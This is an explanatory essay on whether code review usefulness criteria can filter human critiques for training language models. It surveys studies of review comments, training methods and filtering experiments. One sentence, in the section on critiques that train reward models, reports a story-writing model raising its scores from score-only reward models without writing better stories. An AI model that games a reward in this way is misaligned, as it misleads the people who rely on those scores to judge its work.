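# Can the criteria for useful code review comments filter the human critiques used to train AI models?

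## Code review comments, human critiques and what a filter does

In code review, programmers read and comment on one another's changes to a program before those changes become part of it. Researchers have studied for more than a decade which comments the programmers who receive them find useful. Comments do well on several measures when the reviewer names a particular place in the code and makes clear what should change there.

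AI developers now rely on similar writing to train language models: they collect human critiques of answers, programs and stories. A critique is a written judgement of what is wrong or right with a piece of work, and sometimes of how to fix it. Many critiques are vague, some are wrong, and some are impossible to act on. Developers might therefore use the code review findings as a filter, a rule for deciding which critiques to keep for training.

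### How code review works

In the 1970s, reviewing code meant a long meeting where a group went through a program line by line. Code review today is lighter. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) call review "modern code review" when it is informal, regular and done through a software tool.

*Software Engineering at Google* describes the usual sequence. A programmer writes a change in a private workspace and uploads it. The review tool then displays a diff, which shows the lines the change would remove from the existing code and the lines it would add. One or more reviewers read the diff and attach comments. The programmer edits the code, uploads a new version and replies, and this round may repeat. Once a reviewer approves the change (at Google, by marking it "looks good to me") and the programmer has resolved every comment, the change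 goes into the shared code, a step called a commit or a merge depending on the system. Because the programmer needs that approval, they have some reason to act on a reviewer's comments even when the comments are poor.

Code review comments range from replacement code to remarks that require no action. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can leave general remarks, approve the change, or request changes that the author should make before merging, as GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains. The most specific comments contain the replacement code itself, which the author can apply with a single click, according to GitHub's *Giving reviews*. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests that reviewers label minor points "Nit" and purely informative ones "FYI", and encourages them to praise what they like. It also explains that exact instructions aren't always best. Pointing out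 a problem and leaving the fix to the author often helps the author learn, and may lead to a better fix because the author is closer to the code.

### Specific, actionable, correct

Researchers who study scientific peer review have defined useful comments in ways that carry over well. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) divides the usefulness of a review comment into four aspects: actionability, grounding and specificity, verifiability, and helpfulness. The first two matter most here.

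Specificity is how exactly a critique identifies where a problem is and what it is. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, treats these as two parts of one measure, so a comment can locate a passage perfectly without making clear what is wrong with it. Actionability is how clearly a critique implies a change that the recipient could make. It depends on whether the reviewer states the action or leaves the author to infer it, and on whether the action is concrete or vague. The guidelines in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) count an action as vague when the authors know what the reviewer wants but not how to do it.

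Correctness is a separate matter: whether the fault is really there, and whether the proposed change would mend it. Nothing in the definitions of specificity and actionability requires a comment to be true. A small example shows how far apart these properties can come. Here is a function in the Python language that is meant to return the average of a list of scores:

```python
def average(scores):
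    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        total = total + s
    return total / len(scores)
```

And here is a paragraph from a story:

> Marta set the second cup on the table, as she had every morning since March. The coffee in it went cold. She missed her husband terribly. At nine she poured it down the sink and washed the cup.

| Kind of critique | On the function | On the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
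| Vague | "This could be more robust." | "The emotion doesn't quite land for me." |
| Specific and actionable | "The last line divides by zero when the list is empty. Return None in that case." | "The third sentence spells out the grief that the second cup already shows. Cut it." |
| Specific, actionable and wrong | "Python counts from zero, so len(scores) is one too high. Divide by len(scores) - 1." | "Marta is alone, so the second cup is a continuity error. Make it one cup." |

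The vague comments are true, since the function could be more robust and the reader did feel nothing, but they leave the author to find the problem. The critiques in the bottom row score as high on specificity and actionability as those above them, but both are wrong. Python numbers list positions from zero, but `len` returns the number of items, so the suggested edit would make the average of 2 and 4 come out as 6. The other critique is wrong because the second cup is the point of the paragraph.

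Anyone with a Python interpreter can settle the dispute about the function in a few seconds. The paragraph is harder to settle because even the good critique of it is debatable, since a reader may not know whose cup it is without the third sentence.

### Four uses of a critique in training

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that some outputs become more likely and others less. Critiques can enter this process in several forms. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the methods by how much of the wording developers keep, from whole critiques to judgements reduced to a single number. Sorting the methods by what the model must do with the critique is more useful for filtering.

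The most direct use is imitation, in which developers train a critic model by showing it the work and teaching it to produce the critique that a human wrote. The critique has to be one that a reader could have reached from the same material. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, examined 383 pairs of diffs and comments from a widely used dataset of 117,739, and judged 184 of them unsuitable for teaching a model to write actionable comments from the diff alone. Of those 184 comments, 98 called for no change and 61 depended on something outside the diff. Suppose a reviewer of the averaging function had written "we already have a mean function in the utilities file, call that". The comment is specific and actionable, and may well be correct, but a model that sees only the function's five lines cannot know about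 the utilities file. Training on many such comments would teach the model to guess, and a filter that checked only their wording would not remove them.

In a second use, the critique guides a revision and the model learns from the revision. *HelpSteer3* (2025) is a large human dataset of this sort, with more than 7,000 annotators. Some wrote feedback on model responses, and separate groups edited the responses to follow it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model itself makes a first attempt, receives a critique, and makes a second attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce a good second attempt from the original question alone. The reward for each second attempt is its score minus the average score of the first attempts, so attempts that score below that average become less likely. Where a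 reliable score exists, this gives some protection against wrong critiques. The critique has to lead to a better version, but its style hardly matters because the model never has to reproduce it.

How closely the critique follows the attempt can matter too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems by measuring, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its solution, how much the critique shifts the token's probability:

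A(t) = log p(token t | question, critique, earlier tokens) − log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

A positive value makes a token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely. When the critique repeated the correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one, the negative values were concentrated around the error. When it confirmed that a step was correct without repeating it, the values for the correct reasoning tended to be negative, so training made the model less likely to produce that reasoning. The model averaged 35.8% on the test problems with step-by-step critiques, 30.6% with a worked solution, and 19.7% with only a right-or-wrong reward. Those figures come from 30 problems and each method's best point in training, and the critic was a model with access to the solution, so the mechanism is probably more informative than the size of the gap.

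Critiques can also train a reward model, or judge, which scores other models' work. A judge choosing between two answers can pick the better one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among leading models, 20% to 30% of correct picks came with a flawed critique. The paper's remedy is to give the judge 0 for a wrong pick, 1 for a right one, and a bonus when its main arguments also match those in a human critique, after minor quibbles are set aside. A judge therefore needs critiques that contain the deciding reason. "Rename s to score" is a specific and actionable comment on the averaging function, but it would teach a judge almost nothing about whether the function works.

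A judge also has to recognise good work, which may need no fixes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained reward models for short stories on an expert's written reasoning about each story's merits, followed by a score. Reward models trained on the scores alone were much less robust, and the story-writing model soon earned higher scores from them without writing better stories. The expert was a stronger AI model standing in for a person, so this is indirect evidence about human critiques.

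The last use keeps the critique as text on which the model conditions its output, meaning that the critique forms part of the input. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to reproduce a response given the instruction and the feedback that the response received. In their notation the model approximates

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

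where x is the instruction, o the response and c the feedback. A response is likely, then, if the original model would have written it and if it is the sort of response that draws such feedback. Afterwards the user supplies the feedback he or she would like to see, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact, and the model writes accordingly. This method needs feedback that describes the response accurately, praise and mixed verdicts included. A strict actionability filter would do real damage here, since praise contains no request for a change and praise is what the user will later type in.

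Tayal and colleagues warn that conditioning, which trains a model to write a correction when given a critique, may teach the model to follow any critique, even a wrong one.

### Adoption, improvement and training gain

Suppose the author of the averaging function believes the comment about counting from zero and edits the last line. This counts as adoption, because the recipient acted on the critique, but not as improvement, which requires the revised work to be better by a test or judgement independent of the critique. The choice of test also matters, because the mistaken edit happens to make an empty list return zero instead of crashing the program. A tester who tried only an empty list would record a success.

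Training gain is how much better a model performs after training on one set of critiques than after training on another set of equal size. Improvement does not guarantee training gain. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, in which the model earns reward for each, improved the second attempt but barely improved the first. The model had become good at using critiques but had learned little from them that it could apply without them.

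Adoption is by far the easiest of these three quantities to observe. In code review, researchers look for change triggers, which are comments followed by a change at or near the lines they refer to. For scientific papers, they read the authors' replies. *RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks review comments by those replies, from a revision already made, through a specific plan, a vague promise and a defence of the paper as it stands, down to an evasion. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) records separately whether a paper's authors agreed with a comment and whether they committed to acting on it, and counts a promise to address it in future work as action.

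Such records deserve some trust because authors know their own work and have reasons to resist bad advice. But authors also want their work approved or accepted, and giving in on a small point is often quicker than arguing. The records' value as a filter therefore depends on whether adoption of a comment predicts that the work improves and that training on the comment gives better results.

### What a filter can get wrong

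A criteria filter keeps, drops or rewrites critiques based on features of the text, such as specificity and actionability. An outcome filter uses what happened when a person or a model revised the work. Either kind can keep bad critiques or lose good ones. Precision, the share of kept critiques that are good, measures the first failure, and recall, the share of good critiques that are kept, measures the second. For example, if 100 of 200 critiques are worth training on and a filter keeps 50, of which 40 are good, its precision is 80% (40 of 50) and its recall is 40% (40 of 100).

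Whether it is worse to keep bad critiques or discard good ones depends on how the critiques are used. Precision is especially important when a model is trained to imitate them, because every critique that passes the filter becomes an example to copy. Where human critiques are scarce, or where the training method can tolerate some bad ones, discarding 60 good critiques to avoid 90 bad ones may not be worthwhile.

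Four positions on what to do with the critiques follow from this:

- Filter by the criteria: keep the critiques that are specific and actionable.
- Judge critiques by their results: keep the ones that led to a better revision.
- Check correctness first: have someone competent establish that a critique is right before its form counts for anything.
- Keep imperfect feedback: train on vague, mixed and partly mistaken critiques too, with methods that can make use of them.

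## What code review studies found about useful comments

Much of the research on useful review comments goes back to a question that Microsoft managers had about their teams' reviews. As one manager put it, "did it result in a change that wouldn't have been there before". In 2015, Bosu, Greiler and Bird tried to answer that question on a large scale in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. Later researchers borrowed their method, and with it the manager's idea that a useful comment leads to a change. Many of the numbers in this literature depend on that idea, so it needs scrutiny before anyone builds a filter on them.

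### What developers say they value

Bosu and colleagues first interviewed seven Microsoft developers from four projects for half an hour each. Each developer went through 20 to 25 recent review comments on his or her own code, rated each one as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, and explained the rating. The developers rated 145 comments in all and found almost 69% of them at least somewhat useful.

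Developers gave the highest ratings to comments that identified a functional fault or an unusual case in which the code might fail. Developers new to a team also valued pointers to its tools and conventions. Some rated small corrections to names, spacing and typos as useful, while others rated them only somewhat useful. The comments rated not useful were mostly false reports of faults, praise, questions from reviewers trying to understand the code, and remarks about future work. Apart from the false reports, these comments weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't help with the change under review.

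Seven people is a small group, although the researchers kept going until new interviews added nothing new. For *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) sent a survey to more than 4,000 developers in OpenDev, a big open-source community formerly called OpenStack, and received 160 usable responses. When asked an open question about what makes a review useful, 44% mentioned finding defects and 43% mentioned improving code quality. Language came up in 28% of the answers, from developers who wanted criticism to be constructive, respectful and understandable.

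The same developers then rated 16 kinds of comment, first from a short definition of each and then from two real examples. Turzo and Bosu averaged the two ratings. They had also sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, one of OpenDev's most active projects, into the same categories, so it is possible to compare what developers value with what they get. A selection:

| Kind of comment | Average rating out of 5 | Share of the 2,500 comments |
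|---|---|---|
| Functional defect | 4.38 | 0.5% |
| Validation (how the code checks its input) | 4.16 | 3.7% |
| A different approach to the solution | 4.00 | 8.5% |
| Question | 3.99 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.73 | 33.3% |
| Naming | 3.43 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 3.03 | 4.2% |
| Visual layout of the code | 2.92 | 3.9% |

The two groups agree that the subject of a comment matters a great deal, but a filter that checks only whether a comment is specific and actionable would not take its subject into account.

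The survey provides less evidence on whether clarity matters, because Turzo and Bosu deliberately picked example comments that stated clearly what should change or what they were about. The ratings therefore show which subjects developers care about when a comment is already clear, but they can't show how much value a comment loses when it is vague.

### How "useful" came to mean "acted on"

The 145 ratings were too few to train a classifier, a program that sorts comments into useful and not useful, so Bosu and colleagues labelled 844 more comments by hand, using the interviews as a guide. They merged "somewhat useful" into "useful" because the developers had said these comments still improved their code. As a check, all three researchers separately labelled the same 100 comments and differed on only three.

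The people who labeled the comments by hand read each discussion and the code it referred to. If the code's author hadn't replied, they also checked whether the next version included the suggested change. So even the manual labels were based partly on whether authors adopted the suggestions.

Bosu and colleagues then looked for signals that a program could detect automatically. The best was the change trigger, which is whether code at or near a comment changed in a later version. A program can check this because Microsoft's review tool ties each comment to a highlighted piece of code. The researchers tried distances from the same line up to ten lines away. Increasing the distance catches more of the edits that the comment caused, but also more unrelated ones. A distance of one line worked best. By itself, this test identified useful comments with 88% precision and 78% recall.

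The full classifier was a decision tree, which sorts comments through a series of simple tests. It first checked whether the code changed within one line of the comment. It then checked the status of the discussion in the review tool (92% of comments with the status "Won't Fix" were not useful), followed by the number of replies, the round of review and the tone. Bosu and colleagues ran the tree on 1,496,340 comments from five Microsoft projects. It classified 65.5% of them as useful, with little difference between projects.

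Because of that first question, "65.5% were useful" largely means that authors changed the code next to about two thirds of the comments. Any feature that predicts usefulness on these labels therefore mostly predicts an edit. If the averaging function's author acts on the mistaken comment about counting from zero, that comment will probably count as useful. Suppose another reviewer asks whether the list of scores can ever be empty, and the author checks and replies that it can't. This comment will probably count as not useful because no code changed, even though it prompted a worthwhile check.

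The reasoning isn't completely circular, since some of the labels came from developers' own opinions of the comments they received. After building the classifier, Bosu and colleagues asked five developers to judge 125 comments on their recent changes. The developers called 97 of them useful. The classifier labeled 105 as useful, and the developers agreed on 91 of those, for a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 93.8%. This is evidence that developers tend to value the comments they act on.

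This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Calling all 125 comments useful would have given a precision of 78% and a recall of 100%. The developers found 28 comments not useful, which are the ones a filter needs to catch, and the classifier caught 14 of them, as calculated from the published figures. A code author's opinion also doesn't settle whether a comment is correct, because an author who falls for a bad suggestion may well rate it as useful.

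Other researchers adopted the measure in different forms. Rahman, Roy and Kula (2017), in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, used only this measure. They marked each of 1,116 comments from four software systems at one company as useful if the code changed within ten lines of it, and as not useful otherwise. They cite the Microsoft study for this rule, although Bosu and colleagues had found that one line worked better than ten. Turzo and Bosu count a comment as useful if the code's author makes the change, but also, even without an immediate edit, if the author acknowledges the problem or explicitly puts the change off until later.

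| Study | Comments | What makes a comment "useful" | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosu and colleagues | 1,496,340 | A classifier that first checks for a change within one line | 65.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1,116 | A change within ten lines | 55.5% |
| Turzo and Bosu | 2,500 | The author agrees, makes the change or defers it | About 77% |

The three definitions differ too much for these shares to show that OpenDev's reviewers write better comments than Microsoft's.

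### What useful comments look like

In their hand-labelled set, Bosu and colleagues found that words such as "fix", "remove", "should" and "please" were at least twice as likely to occur in useful comments as in the others, while "why", "which" and "how" were at least twice as likely to occur in the others. This is roughly what one would expect given how the comments were labelled, since words that request an edit tend to appear in comments that lead to one.

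Rahman and colleagues went into the text in more detail, comparing five features of useful and not useful comments. The clearest difference was in how many words a comment shared with the code under review. To measure it, they treated the comment and each changed line of code as lists of word counts, a and b, and computed the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator grows with the number of words in common, and the denominator corrects for length. The result is 0 when the comment and the line share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Each comment received the score of the line it matched best. The median was 0.24 for useful comments and 0.17 for the rest, a small to medium difference.

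Sharing words with the code shows that a comment is about that code, but not that the comment is right. For example, the correct comment on the averaging function reads "The last line divides by zero when the list is empty. Return None in that case." If we drop common words such as "the" and "is" and count each remaining word once, nine words are left. Only "return" also occurs in the last line of code, which has four words, so the similarity is 1 / (√9 × √4), or about 0.17. The mistaken comment reads "Python counts from zero, so len(scores) is one too high. Divide by len(scores) - 1." It has eight words left and shares "len" and "scores" with the same line, so its similarity is 2 / (√8 × √4), or about 0.35. By this measure, the mistaken comment looks much more like a useful one.

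The other features differed less between useful comments and the rest. Code elements, such as variable and function names, made up slightly more of the text in useful comments. About 55% of useful comments contained at least one such element, compared with 47% of the others, but the order was reversed in one of the four systems. Useful comments also contained slightly fewer common filler words. Reading ease did not differ between the two groups, perhaps because most comments in both were easy to read. The proportion of questions did not clearly differ either.

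Small differences like these are of little help in judging a single comment. Rahman and colleagues trained a model on the five text features, and it was right 56.6% of the time. About 55% of the comments were useful, so calling every comment useful would have been almost as accurate. A model that used only three measures of the reviewer's experience was right 65.4% of the time, and the best combination of text and experience reached 66.1%. On 366 new comments, about 72% of which were useful, the combined model was right 65% of the time, which is worse than calling every comment useful. It did, however, identify some of the comments that weren't useful, which calling every comment useful can't do.

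Those results might reflect crude features more than a lack of information in the text. Ahmed and Eisty's *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) tested this on three sets of comments: an enlarged version of Rahman's, the OpenDev comments, and a set from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In the Chromium set, a comment counts as useful if the code's author clicked "Done" in response. They predicted usefulness from the comment alone, using 48 text features, simple word counts and several language models.

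Accuracy improved on Rahman and colleagues' results, by an amount that depended heavily on the project. On Rahman's comments, it rose from 57.6% with the old text features to about 64%, compared with about 59% for a baseline that calls every comment useful. On Chromium, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached about 86% after training on examples, compared with 79% for the baseline. Models newer than GPT-4o might well do better. On OpenDev, a model using word counts reached about 84%, compared with 82% for the baseline.

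When most comments are useful, a model can get high accuracy by calling all of them useful, so Ahmed and Eisty also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a model and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4o scored about 0.53 on Chromium but only 0.20 on Rahman's comments. One plausible reason is that the Chromium labels come from authors clicking "Done" to say they have dealt with a comment, while Rahman's come from edits within ten lines of the comment, which may have nothing to do with it.

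The text of a comment helps predict whether the author will act on it, but the relationship varies between datasets. In Chromium, longer comments were less likely to be useful, with a correlation of −0.20 between word count and usefulness. In OpenDev they were more likely to be useful (0.15), and in Rahman's comments length hardly mattered. Words that describe ways of restructuring code should be a rough sign of a suggested fix, but their correlation with usefulness also changed sign, from −0.17 in Chromium to 0.16 in OpenDev. Length probably explains some of that change, since a longer comment has more room for such words. A filter tuned on Chromium could therefore favour the wrong comments in OpenDev.

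### Who wrote the comment

In Rahman's data, the reviewer's experience was a better indicator of a comment's usefulness than its text, and the Microsoft study also linked experience to usefulness. When reviewers had never reviewed a file before, 32% to 37% of their comments on it were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% when they had. The share of useful comments kept rising until about the fifth review of a file, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. New employees also improved over their first year.

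Bosu and colleagues suggest two reasons: people who don't know a file ask questions to understand it, and they report problems that aren't there. These failings are very different for someone choosing training data, because only the second produces false critiques. Labels that depend on code changes don't distinguish between them. The gap between 35% and 70% is large enough that experience must matter, and some researchers do weight training comments by it, but part of the gap may just be that newcomers ask more questions.

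The effect was also much smaller in Rahman's data, where reviewers who had seen the file before wrote 87% of the useful comments and 85% of the not useful ones. Reviewers who had changed the file themselves wrote a slightly smaller share of the useful comments (46%) than of the not useful ones (49%).

Turzo and Bosu used regression to estimate how each of 15 factors, including the reviewer's experience and facts about the code, related to the usefulness of their 2,500 comments. They scored a comment 0 if it was not useful, and otherwise gave it the average rating that developers had given to examples of its kind. Comments were more useful when the reviewer had contributed more code to the project. Experience with the particular file made no significant difference, contrary to the Microsoft result. Reviewers who had been on the project longer wrote slightly less useful comments, apparently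 because some had been there for years without contributing much.

All 15 factors together explained very little. Turzo and Bosu report McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares how probable the observed scores are under the full model and under a model that predicts the same score for every comment:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(full model) / ln L(constant model)

Here L is the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data. The measure is 0 when the factors don't improve the model's fit. The result was 0.026, which loosely means that the factors explain 2.6% of the variation, although the measure isn't strictly a share of variance.

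The regression left out the text of the comments, so this result doesn't show that usefulness is close to random. Turzo and Bosu had labelled their comments before the survey showed how much developers cared about language, and they doubted that outsiders could judge whether a comment was respectful or easy to understand. The scoring doesn't account for wording either, so two useful comments on documentation get the same score even if one is precise and the other barely makes sense. The regression shows that facts about the reviewer and the code are poor predictors of usefulness by themselves, but it doesn't measure how much the wording matters.

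### The conflict over questions

The studies disagree most about questions. The Microsoft developers rated questions from reviewers who wanted to understand the code as not useful, because answering them did not improve it. The OpenDev developers rated questions 3.99 out of 5, sixth among the 16 kinds of comments and almost the same as suggestions for a different approach. The data on what code authors did are also inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues found that useful and not useful comments did not differ significantly in their share of questions. Ahmed and Eisty found that Chromium comments with a larger share of questions were less likely to be useful (a correlation of −0.21), but they found almost no correlation in OpenDev.

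Some of this difference comes from what people were judging. The Microsoft developers judged real questions that colleagues had asked them about their own code. In the survey, OpenDev developers rated a general description and two examples that the researchers had chosen for clarity, and only had to imagine that they had written the code. Because they didn't have to answer the questions, they could more easily rate them generously.

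"Question" also covers at least two kinds of comment. A reviewer who writes "Why is this a loop?" wants information, while "Shouldn't this handle an empty list?" is closer to a polite request for a change. The Microsoft developers seem to have made this distinction, because they found questions somewhat useful when these led them to think of another way to write the code. About a dozen OpenDev respondents likewise wrote, in their own words, that they valued questions leading to a better design. The two groups' views may therefore be closer than the headline numbers suggest. Turzo and Bosu also overstate the difference by reporting that the Microsoft developers dismissed discussions of design. According to the 2015 paper, those developers found such discussions useful in most cases.

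The usefulness labels explain some of the rest. When a reviewer asks for information, the author usually just replies. A rule based on nearby edits will miss the value of that exchange, and the author has little reason to click "Done" after only explaining something. This would help explain the negative correlation in Chromium, but not why Rahman and colleagues, who also relied on edits, found so little difference.

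A filter that dropped every question would remove 13.6% of the OpenDev comments, including many that developers say they value. Keeping the questions that imply a change and dropping those that only ask for information would fit both groups' views better, but it would be harder because the same words can serve either purpose. One comment in Rahman's data reads, in full, "Only check postable services?" Rahman and colleagues took it as a request for clarification, and the code's author changed nothing, but another reader could easily take it as a suggestion.

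### Clear comments, and the later names

In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied clarity instead of usefulness, which avoided the problem of judging comments by later code changes. They object to measuring usefulness by what happens after a comment because that also depends on many other things, including who wrote the code. They drew three qualities of a clear comment from earlier research: relevance to the change, informativeness and good expression. They discussed these with 11 engineers at a large technology company, then surveyed 103 people with code review experience.

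About 90% of respondents considered relevance important, compared with more than 85% for informativeness and 79% for expression. These high figures are not very surprising, because the survey named each quality and asked how important it was. Respondents' written answers about how they would judge each quality are more informative. Chen and colleagues called a criterion essential if it came up at least 15 times and optional if it came up 5 to 14 times.

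Chen and colleagues' essential criteria are that the comment concerns the change in question, makes its intention clear, gives a reason or some context, gets to the point, and is polite and objective. Giving the location of the problem and suggesting what to do next are both optional. These criteria don't quite match what a filter based on specificity and actionability would probably require. In one of their examples, a reviewer wrote only "please revert this change", which is perfectly actionable but gives no reason. Questions also fare better under these criteria than they did with the Microsoft developers, because wanting an answer can count as a clear intention.

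Chen and colleagues then applied the criteria to 2,438 comments from open-source projects in nine programming languages. To pass on a quality, a comment had to meet all of its essential criteria and at least one of the optional ones. Of the comments, 28.8% failed on at least one quality: 19.3% lacked information, 11.4% fell short on relevance and 5.8% on expression. Many human comments are therefore unclear by the standards of the people who write and receive them. This result doesn't depend on how developers responded to the comments.

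What researchers now call the "specificity" and "actionability" of critiques mostly corresponds to things these studies had already measured or asked about. For specificity, the studies looked at the vocabulary a comment shares with the code, the code elements it mentions and the location it gives. For actionability, they looked at verbs such as "fix" and "remove", a clear intention, a suggested next step and, most of all, whether the code's author changed something. These measures match the two terms only loosely, because a comment can repeat half the words of a line without making clear what is wrong with it, and an author can act on a comment that never said what to do.

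The studies also provide little evidence on whether pointing to a specific location makes a comment more useful, because nearly all the comments they compared, useful or not, already did so. Microsoft's tool attached every comment to a highlighted piece of code, and Rahman and colleagues used only comments attached to a line. Critiques of an essay or a chatbot's answer often come with no location, so other evidence is needed to establish whether adding one helps.

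Correctness counts for even less in Chen's criteria. The closest criterion, that the comment shows a correct understanding of the change, is optional. The mistaken comment on the averaging function would pass on all three qualities because it concerns the change, points to the disputed expression, gives a reason, proposes an edit, and is brief and polite.

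## The case for filtering by specificity and actionability

Reading a review comment is often enough to tell whether it names a problem and asks for a change, while judging whether it is correct usually requires understanding the code. This is the main practical attraction of the criteria filter. Developers can run it over an archive of critiques as soon as they get it, without executing code, waiting for revisions or finding experts, even if nobody recorded the critiques' results.

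Archives of review comments need filtering. Chen and colleagues found more than a quarter of comments unclear, and they note that earlier researchers mostly trained comment-writing models without selecting the comments for quality. CodeReviewer, a large and widely used dataset, was cleaned with hand-written rules and a trained classifier, but many poor comments remained. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) judged 98 of 270 randomly chosen comments from the dataset (36%) unsuitable for training. Centellas-Claros and colleagues, who also ruled out comments that depend on code outside the diff, put the share at 48%.

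There is also a reason to expect vague comments to do harm in imitation training, and not just to waste space. This kind of training makes the human's comment more probable given the code. How much the code helps to predict a comment is

log p(comment | code) − log p(comment)

For "This could be more robust", the difference is close to zero because the comment would suit almost any function. A model can learn to write it without learning anything about reading code, and if such comments are common, writing one is a safe guess. "The last line divides by zero when the list is empty" is unlikely for most functions but much more likely for the averaging function, so a model has to use the code to predict it. The mistaken comment about counting from zero also depends on the code, so this argument favours specific comments over vague ones whether or not they are true.

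### Training on fewer comments

Liu and colleagues tested the simplest version of the filter, which drops poor comments and leaves the rest unchanged. They called a comment valid if it clearly expressed a problem and the action needed to improve the code. They called it noisy if it requested no direct change or was hard to understand. One of their examples of a noisy comment is "Why do we have this flag?"

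Liu and colleagues then used three language models to sort the 270 comments they had labelled by hand. They tried prompts with and without the code diff, and with and without a list of extra rules. Prompts containing only the comment generally worked best. Adding the diff tended to make the sorting worse, and they suspect that the longer prompts distracted the models. This supports the idea that the comment's text is enough to apply the criteria. It also means that the filter they later used had no access to the code, so it could not check whether a comment about the code was right.

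GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, kept 74 of the 270 comments. Of these, 63 were valid, a precision of 85%, but it rejected 109 other valid comments. The small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, kept 194, of which 146 were valid, a precision of 75%. Keeping all 270 would have given a precision of 64%. Both models tended to wrongly accept questions that contained technical terms but suggested no improvement.

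GPT-3.5 kept 39,625 of the 117,739 training comments, and Llama 3 kept 87,872. The GPT-3.5 run cost about $50 and took 39 hours. Liu and colleagues estimate that the same work would have taken people 2,000 hours.

They used each cleaned set to train two models that write review comments: CodeT5, a general model for code, and a model also called CodeReviewer, which starts from CodeT5 and has been trained on much more review data. They also trained both models on random subsets of the same sizes as the cleaned sets, so the difference between the results is a training gain in the strict sense.

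To score the models, they used BLEU, which measures how much of a generated comment's wording also occurs in the human reviewer's comment:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the generated comment that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP lowers the score of comments that are too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and scores for review comments are low because two reviewers can make the same point in entirely different words. These are the results for the CodeReviewer model:

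| Training set | Comments | All test comments | Valid ones | Noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.41 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.02 |
| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.43 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 5.18 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 5.66 |

Liu and colleagues tested every model on the same uncleaned test set. Models trained on the filtered sets scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher overall than those trained on the random sets, and the gap was larger on test comments that people had labelled valid. The filtered models did worse on the noisy comments, which is desirable because a model should not be good at predicting noise. CodeT5 gained about as much overall. Trained on the comments that GPT-3.5 kept, it scored 5.67, almost level with the CodeReviewer model trained on the full dataset, even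 though CodeReviewer had extra training on about 2.5 million comments.

Training on a random third of the data worked nearly as well as training on all of it (5.63 against 5.73), so discarding comments did very little harm here. That explains how GPT-3.5 could discard most of the valid comments and still produce the better training set. The result fits the expectation that precision matters most in imitation training, at least when critiques are plentiful.

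It is harder to tell how much of the gain reflects better content. Requests for changes share a lot of phrasing, so a model that had only learned to write more of them would also score higher on the valid comments. Liu and colleagues therefore had two people rate the comments that the models generated for 100 code changes, without knowing which model had written which. The average score for information rose from 3.44 out of 5 with the original data to 4.27 with data selected by GPT-3.5 and 4.08 with data selected by Llama 3. Relevance rose from 2.48 out of 3 to 2.77 and 2.72, respectively.

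In one example, a human reviewer asked for a variable name in a different style. The model trained on the original data wrote "What is the purpose of this line?", while the one trained on GPT-3.5's selection asked for the variable to be renamed and suggested a suitable name. This is a real improvement, but the raters gave high scores for stating a problem, proposing a concrete fix and pointing to a location, which are much the same qualities the filter had selected for. They didn't check whether the comments were correct. Liu and colleagues say that their "valid" comments may be technically wrong, and that the trained models may invent names that don't exist in the code.

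### Rewriting comments instead

A vague comment can still refer to a real fault, and dropping it loses what the reviewer noticed. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) started with 176,613 comments from the same source as Liu's, dropped very few and rewrote the rest. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, for every step.

The model first wrote what it considered an ideal comment on the code change, then used it as a reference to score the human's comment from 1 to 10 on relevance, clarity and conciseness. It also recorded whether the comment was civil and whether it prescribed an action, described something or asked for clarification. Ben Sghaier and colleagues included the reference because the model had tended to score everything 9 or 10 in early trials. They dropped the 5,895 comments that scored below 4 for relevance,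 such as "This is gross", reasoning that no rewording can make an irrelevant comment relevant. Given the code diff, the model then rewrote the remaining 170,718 comments to be clearer, shorter and more polite without changing their message. The resulting dataset is called CuREV.

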